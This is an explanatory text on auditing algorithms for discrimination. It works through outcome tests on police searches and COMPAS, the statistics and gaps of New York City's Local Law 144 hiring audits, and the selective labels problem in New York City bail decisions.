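Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. A search is a burden, so here the test indicates discrimination when officers search a group more often but find contraband less often. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that officers in about a third of the agencies had discriminated against white people relative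 to Black people, which conflicts with most earlier research. The police records were too incomplete for Gaebler and Goel to check their assumption directly. They tested only the decision to search, so they could not detect bias in whom officers stopped.

A decision-maker may be discriminating even when the test result is inconclusive. Suppose the bank in the first example turned away half of the group B applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, while approving everyone in group A with the same chance. It would approve only 40 people in group B, but 75% of them would repay, the same as in group A, so the test would miss the discrimination. This is more likely when base rates are far apart.

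The test is also inconclusive for COMPAS. The software flagged Black defendants more often, but the flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than the flagged white ones. ProPublica's figures therefore neither establish nor rule out that COMPAS applied a lower threshold of risk to Black defendants.

### Arrests and actual crime

All of these figures measure reoffending by new arrests. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people who appear not to have reoffended probably did. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, every comparison between the groups may be misleading. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 70% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 45% and 35%, although the true rates are equal.

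Cofone and Khern-Am-Nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this objection against Northpointe's defence. They argue that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on whom police arrest, so a difference in arrest rates cannot justify a difference in scores. They also dispute the claim that making scores fairer makes them less accurate. If the arrest records are biased, a score that matches them less closely might predict actual crime better.

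The objection also weakens ProPublica's case, because its false positives are people who were not arrested again, and some of them may have committed crimes that police did not solve. A partial remedy is to measure reoffending by crimes that police miss less often. ProPublica also tested COMPAS's separate violence score against later arrests for violent crime. The false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, so the gap is not limited to minor offences, where police have more discretion. But arrests for violent crime may also be biased, and more than half of violent crimes go unsolved.

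### From scores to effects on people

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) raises the broader objection that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about its effects on people, which also depend on the institution using it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, for example, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed their decisions less. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been, and testing them alone would not have revealed the disparity.

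Narayanan also argues that a system can be unjust without any disparity between groups. Jailing people for crimes they might commit may wrong all of them, whatever their race. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no such company that has let independent auditors check whether its software can predict who will do the job well.

Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can be useful for diagnosis, provided nobody treats them as targets. Finding bias has sometimes led to change, though Narayanan considers this rare. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

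The Kentucky example is a good reason to audit more than the score. But discovering what had happened required comparing many bail decisions, before and after the change and across counties. That comparison was also a population-level audit, but of the judges' decisions instead of the software's predictions.

### What to decide before testing

An auditor who calculates every measure at every cut-off will usually find one that the system passes and another that it fails. The auditor should therefore choose, before seeing any results, the decision to examine, the outcome to use and the groups to compare. A comparison by race alone would have missed that, in Broward County, 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

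The choice of measure should depend on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, the Broward figures would mean sentences about 2.6 months longer on average for Black defendants who would not have reoffended than for white defendants who would not have. When a flag brings help, as in the hospital's care-management programme, missing someone who needs it is the more important error.

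The auditor also needs to know how the people using the software weigh the two kinds of error, because this determines the cut-off. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false flag. Narayanan describes a survey with the opposite result, in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The researchers concluded that even short periods in jail do so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people who should be detained. An auditor cannot use statistics to settle which error is worse, but should record whose view the cut-off reflects.

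Finally, the auditor should decide how large a gap matters. Some fields have a conventional limit, such as the four-fifths rule for selection rates in American hiring, but such a rule does not determine how large a difference in false positive rates is acceptable.

### Why a disparity does not identify its cause

Several causes could produce the same gap in false positive rates. Black defendants in Broward County might have had longer criminal records, the software might have given some answers too much weight, or police might have arrested people from the two groups at different rates for the same conduct. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72. Those factors account for part of the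 gap, but the rest could reflect something the data did not record.

Adjustment can also hide discrimination. Gaebler and Goel give the example of police who search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many residents from racial minorities, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood will find no difference between racial groups.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the gap in COMPAS. Cofone and Khern-Am-Nuai use methods designed to separate cause from correlation, and conclude that race itself raises the scores and that the software amplifies a bias already in the data. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to reconstruct parts of the secret formula from public records. It disputes some of ProPublica's claims about how the software works, and suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated.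 The right remedy depends on the cause. A county can correct miscalculated scores by checking the forms, but if the arrest records are biased, even a correctly calculated score will reproduce the bias.

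## New York City's hiring audits: sample sizes and missing data

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. ProPublica had thousands of Broward County cases to compare, with each defendant's race on record, but an employer often has only a few applicants from some groups and doesn't know the race or sex of many others.

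### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to replace human judgement in hiring or promotion, or to "substantially assist" it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's narrow definition of that phrase. Software meets it only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that uses covered software must hire an independent auditor and tell applicants that it uses the software.

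If the software selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it moves forward, called the selection rate. If the software scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

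The auditor has to do this for men and women, for each racial and ethnic group, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form larger employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The form has seven racial and ethnic groups, so a complete audit contains 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 rates.

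Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with the law if it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also does not account for qualifications, so, like the benchmark test in the lending example, it can suggest discrimination where there is none or miss real discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule

Most people who read these audits compare the ratios with 0.8. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called this threshold "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate whether the job justifies the selection method.

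The four-fifths rule doesn't adjust for the number of applicants. Suppose software gives every applicant a 5% chance of selection, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. It should select about 50 of each, but chance typically moves each number up or down by about seven. In roughly a quarter of such audits, one sex will have an impact ratio below 0.8 even though the software treats both alike. The rule can also miss a large difference that chance doesn't explain. If an employer selects 50% of 100,000 men and 45% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, even though 5,000 fewer women than men have moved forward.

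The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Software that accepts 95% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of about 0.95, yet it rejects women twice as often. Gerchick and colleagues found two products, for plagiarism detection and image analysis, where being selected was the bad outcome. They left both out of their analysis of impact ratios because a low ratio for these products means the software flagged a group less often.

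### How many applicants an audit needs

A significance test compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance could produce. Suppose an auditor has n people from each of two groups, whose true selection rates are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

S = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor raises the alarm only when the observed difference exceeds z₁ = 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If a real difference sat exactly on that limit, the audit would detect it only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be a further z₂ = 0.84 standard errors beyond the limit, so that p₁ − p₂ = (z₁ + z₂)S. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

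n = (z₁ + z₂)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The impact ratio is 0.8 in every row below, but the number of people needed rises steeply as selection becomes rarer.

| Selection rates | Difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 385 |
| 20% and 16% | 4 points | 1,443 |
| 5% and 4% | 1 point | 6,735 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 0.2 points | 34,959 |

When selection is rare, the number of people selected matters more than the number who apply. The audits in the last two rows each need about 340 or 350 people selected from the favoured group and 270 or 280 from the other. An employer that selects 30 people a year cannot reach those numbers, however many apply.

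These figures are for detecting any difference at all. Showing that the true ratio is below 0.8 is harder. If it is 0.75, for example, the auditor has to distinguish 0.75 from 0.8 instead of from 1.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Groups of applicants are rarely the same size. If the larger group has k times as many members as the smaller one, the number needed in the smaller group is

n₂ = (z₁ + z₂)²[p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k]/(p₁ − p₂)²

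Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants and the software selects 4% of its members, compared with 5% of everyone else. Then k is 49, and the audit needs about 3,090 members of the smaller group, which means about 154,000 applicants in all. With 10,000 applicants, the smaller group would have 200 members. The software would select about eight of them instead of ten, and the audit would have about an 11% chance of detecting the difference.

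Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that the omitted groups were often Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander applicants, and American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. Leaving out a tiny group avoids publishing a ratio that is mostly noise, but the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. Under the 2% limit, a group of 20 among 1,000 applicants is too large to leave out, while an auditor with a million applicants may omit a group of 15,000, nearly five times as many as the calculation above requires.

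Combining race and sex makes the groups even smaller. If half of the 2% group are women, those women are 1% of applicants, and an audit would need about 305,000 applicants to detect the same gap between them and everyone else.

A complete audit also produces 23 rates, which allow 20 comparisons with the highest group in each category: one by sex, six by race and 13 by sex and race combined. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an audit of software that treated every group equally would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure will differ because the comparisons overlap, and repeating the audit every year adds more chances. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.02. For rates of 5% and 4%, the number needed in each of two equal groups then rises from 6,735 to about 12,800. For the women who are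 1% of applicants, the total number of applicants needed rises from 305,000 to about 579,000.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, collected 386 impact ratios from audits published in the law's first months, and 96% were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The samples differ, but the results are compatible because a single audit can report many ratios. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, an audit with 20 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8 about 56% of the time.

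All the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. Real racial disparities would produce that pattern, but so would chance, because many racial groups are small, while men and women are both large groups. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the software selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. In the rest, there was little pattern in which group did worse.

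### Pooled data and invented applicants

Since few employers have enough applicants, the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same software, even for different kinds of job. Pooling makes the sample larger but can hide discrimination. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine select 10% of each group. The tenth uses the software for a job where it favours men, and selects 10% of men but 5% of women. The pooled rates are 10% and 9.5%, so all ten employers can publish an impact ratio of 0.95, including the one whose own ratio is 0.5.

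Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist at any individual employer. Suppose one employer has 800 male and 200 female applicants and selects 20% of each group, while another has 200 male and 800 female applicants and selects 5% of each group. Together, they select 170 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.47. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by calculating the gap at each employer first, then checking whether the gaps are similar enough to average.

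Readers of the published audits usually can't do this. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included, and the law allows an audit to include none. They also found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue's hiring software that contained identical figures. The most likely explanation is that these audits share some underlying results, but none of the documents made that clear.

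The law permits "test data", meaning anything other than records of the software's actual use, when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Of the 44 audit reports in the study, some of which could contain several audits, 75% used real records, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group nearly the same rate however the software treats real people, so an impact ratio close to 1 from such scores is not evidence that the software is fair. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

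### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Employers generally learn applicants' race and sex by asking, and many choose not to answer. Under the law, auditors leave these applicants out of the impact ratios but must report how many there are. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those with complete records.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each ratio. Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the software selected s, and suppose that x other applicants did not state their group. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate is lowest when the software selected none of them and highest when it selected them all:

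s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. Suppose software selects 100 of 1,000 men and 90 of 1,000 women, and another 500 applicants do not state their sex.

| Assumption about the 500 | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the law does | 90/1,000 = 9.0% | 0.90 |
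| All are women, none selected | 90/1,500 = 6.0% | 0.60 |
| All are women, all selected | 590/1,500 = 39.3% | 3.93 |
| Half are women, none of those selected | 90/1,250 = 7.2% | 0.72 |

With the first method, in which all the missing people are assumed to belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That figure is a share of ratios, not products, and covers only audits that disclosed how many people were missing. The assumption is extreme, since the missing people cannot all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. They doubt that this assumption is realistic either, because research on how employers collect such data suggests that people who don't answer differ from those who do.

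The impact ratio could be even lower than the 0.60 in the table's extreme version, which holds men's selection rate fixed. Suppose the employer's records show that the software selected 50 of the 500. If those 50 were men and the 450 it rejected were women, the true rates would be 150 of 1,050 men (14.3%) and 90 of 1,450 women (6.2%), giving an impact ratio of 0.43. If the 50 were women and the 450 were men, women's selection rate would be 1.93 times men's, so knowing the number selected also rules out the absurd 3.93.

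Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people who did not state their group, along with a range for every ratio. Employers could easily supply the data for those rates, since they know whom they selected even when they don't know the person's sex. Auditors could also estimate the missing information from people's names, but those guesses introduce their own errors.

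If every number in the example were ten times larger, chance would matter much less, but the range caused by applicants who didn't answer would be exactly as wide. To narrow it, an employer has to persuade a larger share of applicants to answer.

### What auditors are not allowed to see

An auditor may also lack the information needed to test how an employer uses the software. Most employers license it from a vendor, which keeps the model and its training data. Auditors interviewed in earlier research said they had serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed. Local Law 144 does not specify what access auditors must have.

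For software that scores applicants, even the required figure can be misleading, because the law uses the share of each group scoring above the median, while an employer may interview only the top few per cent. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
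|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as the law requires | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| Top 5% of all applicants | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

An auditor who receives only the number of people above the median will report a ratio of 0.85 and cannot discover the 0.66. The two ratios differ because the same small difference in averages has a larger proportional effect far from the middle of the curve. With everyone's scores, the auditor could calculate the ratio at each employer's actual cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, which would also help an employer that later changes its cut-off.

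Restricted access is worse when the employer or vendor chooses which records to hand over. Suppose software selects 5% of men and 3.75% of women, a true ratio of 0.75. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, an audit has about a 38% chance of finding a ratio of 0.8 or more by luck. A vendor that can calculate the ratio for three separate periods of that size and submit only the best has about a 76% chance of reporting 0.8 or more, and the published figures would not show that it had left out the other two.

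Basic facts about the audits are often missing too. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the software, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not find the kind of job. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to reuse the previous year's data. Without a version number, a reader who sees a ratio change from one year to the next can't tell whether the vendor altered the software or a different set of people applied.

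Some companies nonetheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening, but it did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that products had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that auditor had failed a product on anything.

### Employers that publish nothing

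The published audits come from a small and probably unusual set of employers. About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such software, or they might have decided that theirs doesn't meet the city's definition. Two employers with identical software can disagree about whether it does, because the definition depends on how much weight they give its output. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They could therefore measure how many employers complied openly, but not how many violated the law.

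An employer that receives a poor ratio might also risk a fine rather than publish evidence that applicants could use in court. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. If some employers make this choice, the published ratios are more favourable than those of hiring software in general. A larger sample of published audits would not correct this, even with complete data on their applicants.

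### Enforcement and the law in late 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator on one call told the caller to complain to the employer.

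The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of the 17, so the figure isn't a count of companies that broke the law. The companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made, so the review could find defective audits but not employers that had failed to publish a required one.

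The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which is weak reassurance because it relies on complaints and was not receiving most of the test complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including recommendations to handle complaints better and get more technical help with reviewing audits. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who describe this response, work for DCI Consulting, a company that conducts Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

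The department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a division for research and data analysis. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

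The federal government is moving the other way. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The Review adds that other agencies could still apply the guidelines. Employment experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers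 to keep testing for adverse impact in the meantime. Another National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), explains that the European Union has amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to December 2027.

None of the federal changes repeals Local Law 144, which requires impact ratios without referring to the four-fifths rule. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report, which could affect the law more directly because the city takes its categories of race and sex from that report. The city could write its own categories, but employers that no longer have to report their workers' race and sex to the federal government may put less effort into collecting such data from applicants.

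## Bail decisions: outcomes that are never observed

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial. Court records can show whether a released defendant turned up in court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so if released. Auditors of bail decisions therefore often lack a fact that nobody could have recorded, whereas employers who don't know an applicant's race could have asked.

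This is called the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju and colleagues. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it is common wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, or an employer how well those it rejected would have done the job.

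Judges try to keep the riskiest people in jail, so released defendants are not a random sample. An auditor who checks a risk score only against released defendants is testing it on people judges considered safe, and may overestimate its accuracy.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Suppose judges release 70 of every 100 defendants, and 15% of those released miss court. That makes 10.5 known failures per 100 defendants. If none of the 30 people in jail would have missed court, the failure rate for everyone is 10.5%. If all 30 would have, it is 40.5%. In general, if judges release a share r of defendants and a share m of those released miss court, the rate μ for everyone satisfies

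rm ≤ μ ≤ rm + (1 − r)

These limits are called worst-case bounds because they rely on no assumptions about the missing outcomes. The distance between them is 1 − r, the share of defendants in jail. As with job applicants of unknown race or sex, collecting more cases would not narrow the range.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses data on 758,027 defendants whom New York City police arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed court. Because we can't observe whether the detained defendants would have missed court, the rate if everyone had been released could be anywhere from 11.2%, if none of them would have, to 37.6%, if all of them would have.

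A comparison between two groups is even more uncertain, because the missing outcomes could all be good in one group and all bad in the other. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines 595,186 New York City cases from the same period. It counts a defendant as committing misconduct if they missed court or were rearrested before the case ended.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
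|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released and committed misconduct (lowest possible risk) | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| In jail, outcome unknown | 23.3% | 30.5% |
| Highest possible risk | 43.7% | 53.6% |

If Black defendants' average risk is at its lowest possible value and white defendants' is at its highest, Black defendants are 20.6 percentage points less likely than white defendants to commit misconduct. In the opposite case, they are 33.2 points more likely to. The range is 53.8 points wide, the sum of the two detention rates. Without further assumptions, an auditor can't tell from almost 600,000 cases which group has the higher average risk, and so can't tell whether the difference in release rates reflects a difference in risk.

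### Filling in outcomes from similar defendants

The simplest way to narrow the range is to assign each detained defendant the failure rate of released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. Statisticians call this imputation. It is correct if, among people with the same recorded features, those detained would have missed court as often as those released did. Outcomes that meet this condition are called "missing at random".

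Judges see things that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and 30 of them have a tattoo. Of those 30, 60% would miss court, compared with 10% of the other 70. A judge who knows this detains the 30 and releases the 70, of whom seven miss court. Imputing the same 10% rate to the detained defendants gives three who would have missed court, when the true number is 18. The estimated rate for all 100 is therefore 10% instead of 25%.

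Imputation also requires that some defendants of every kind were released. In New York City, judges almost always deny bail in cases of murder, kidnapping, arson and serious drug dealing, so there are few similar released defendants whose outcomes can be used. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail in such cases, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw.

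One proposal is to use the experts' decision as the missing outcome in the kinds of case where nearly all of them would decide the same way. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested a version of this method in simulations modelled partly on calls to a child-abuse hotline. The simulations gave the experts different kinds of shared bias, and the method did best in all of them except its known failure case. Agreement is poor evidence if the experts share a prejudice, because the analyst then records that prejudice as the outcome.

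### Asking how wrong the imputation could be

An auditor who doubts that the outcomes are missing at random can calculate how the answer changes as the assumption weakens. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose people in jail would have missed court α times as often as those released. The rate for everyone is then

μ = m[r + α(1 − r)]

With 70% released and 15% of them missing court, the results are as follows.

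| How many times riskier the people in jail are | Their failure rate | Failure rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 45% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 75% | 33.0% |
| 6.67 | 100% | 40.5% |

An auditor who is confident that the people in jail are at least as risky as those released, but no more than twice as risky, can narrow the range from 30 points to 4.5, but the data can't confirm those limits. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) criticise the common practice of imputing outcomes as though the records held everything that influenced the decision. They instead give a range for an algorithm's performance under a stated limit on the influence of unrecorded factors.

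Comparisons between groups are especially sensitive to this choice. In the figures from Arnold and colleagues, Black defendants' average risk is 6.6 points higher than white defendants' if detained defendants in each group are as risky as released ones. If detained defendants are twice as risky in both groups, the gap is 10.6 points. But if detained white defendants are twice as risky as released ones, while detained and released Black defendants are equally risky, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points. That would happen if judges were good at identifying risky white defendants but detained Black defendants more or less at random. An auditor who uses the same multiplier for both groups assumes that judges are equally good at identifying risky defendants in each, which may be the point in dispute.

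### Contraction: starting from the most lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method avoids guessing the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. To test whether a strict judge could have made better choices about whom to detain, it uses the cases of a lenient judge, who has released more people and so has more outcomes on record.

Suppose two judges each hear the cases of 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 miss court. The auditor takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the ten with the highest risk predicted by an algorithm. If six of those ten missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did.

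| | In jail | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's decisions, plus the algorithm's ten | 20 | 12 |

Jailing ten of the released defendants at random would have prevented two failures on average. The strict judge's extra detentions prevented four, and the algorithm's choices would have prevented six. Every outcome in the calculation is on record because the algorithm only jails people who had been released.

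The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar defendants. New York City comes close to this, because judges rotate between courtrooms and shifts, and defendants appear shortly after arrest before whichever judge is on duty. If a lenient judge usually heard minor cases, that judge's low failure rate would reflect the type of case.

The method also assumes that the lenient judge is no better than the strict one at spotting risks that the records omit. The lenient judge chooses the first ten people in jail, so if that judge notices tattoos and the strict one doesn't, the algorithm's result partly reflects the lenient judge's skill. Contraction also can't evaluate a policy that frees any of those ten people, which includes every policy that releases more than 90.

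### What the method found in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on the age, current charge and criminal record of released defendants, and tested it on 110,938 cases not used in training. It predicted only whether someone would miss court, an outcome the paper calls "crime", because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Among the riskiest 1% of defendants, the model predicted that 62.6% would miss court. Judges released nearly half of these people, and 56.3% of those released did miss court.

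A judge who released high-risk defendants might have accepted the risk rather than failed to recognise it. Contraction can separate these explanations, because a stricter judge who ranks people correctly should also jail the riskiest of the defendants whom a more lenient judge would release. The researchers compared judges who sat in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest 60.6%.

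Judges in the second most lenient fifth detained an extra 6.6% of all defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If they had detained the same number in order of the model's predictions, they would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. Following the model, they could have achieved the 9.9% reduction by detaining only an extra 2.8%. Averaged over the four stricter groups, following the model would have achieved the same reductions with 48.2% as many additional detentions.

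These gains could have come from the lenient judges' skill at screening out hidden risks, so the researchers trained another model only on people those judges had released. If the judges had this skill, the model should have predicted too few failures among people released by stricter judges, but its predictions were about right. In a separate test, a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions outperformed the judges. The researchers concluded that the unrecorded factors that moved judges away from their usual practice, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly made their decisions worse.

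Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the model make every decision, including releasing people whom judges had detained. They had to impute whether those people would have missed court, because no outcome was observed for them. At the judges' own release rate, the model reduced missed court dates by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail 42.0% fewer people with the same number of missed dates. The simulation assumed that judges would always follow the model.

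Most of the first gain came from detaining high-risk people whose outcomes were on record. To test the rest, the researchers used the imputed rate only for the share of people at each level of predicted risk whom the most lenient judges released. In the harshest version, they assumed that everyone else at that level would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates fell to about 14% and the reduction in jail numbers to about 19%. Hidden information could therefore account for much of the estimated benefit, but not all of it under this test.

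The results describe judges as a group. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed New York City decisions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This estimate does not imply that an algorithm would outperform every judge.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

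Contraction compares decisions but does not estimate how many jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Arnold and colleagues estimate this by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If that judge heard a random sample of cases, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants.

No judge releases everyone, but a very lenient one narrows the range of possible misconduct rates. Suppose a judge with randomly assigned cases releases 90% of defendants, and 30% of those released commit misconduct. If the judge had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been between 27% and 37%, depending on how the detained 10% would have behaved. Because cases are assigned randomly, the same bounds apply to all defendants, apart from sampling error.

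To get a single estimate, the auditor fits a line to the results of many judges. Suppose the misconduct rate among those released is 24% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 27% for those who release 80%, and 30% for those who release 90%. The misconduct rate rises three points for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so a straight line reaches 33% at a release rate of 100%.

Arnold and colleagues did this separately for white and Black defendants, using 268 judges. They fitted a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a local linear estimate, which gave most weight to the most lenient judges.

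| Method | White defendants' average risk | Black defendants' average risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 points |

All three estimates of the difference fall well inside the original range of −20.6 to 33.2 points. But even with this much data, the local linear estimates have standard errors of 1.4 points for white defendants and 1.6 for Black defendants, whereas the standard error of the misconduct rate among released white defendants is only about 0.1 points if cases are independent. A small county with a handful of judges would be very unlikely to get a useful estimate.

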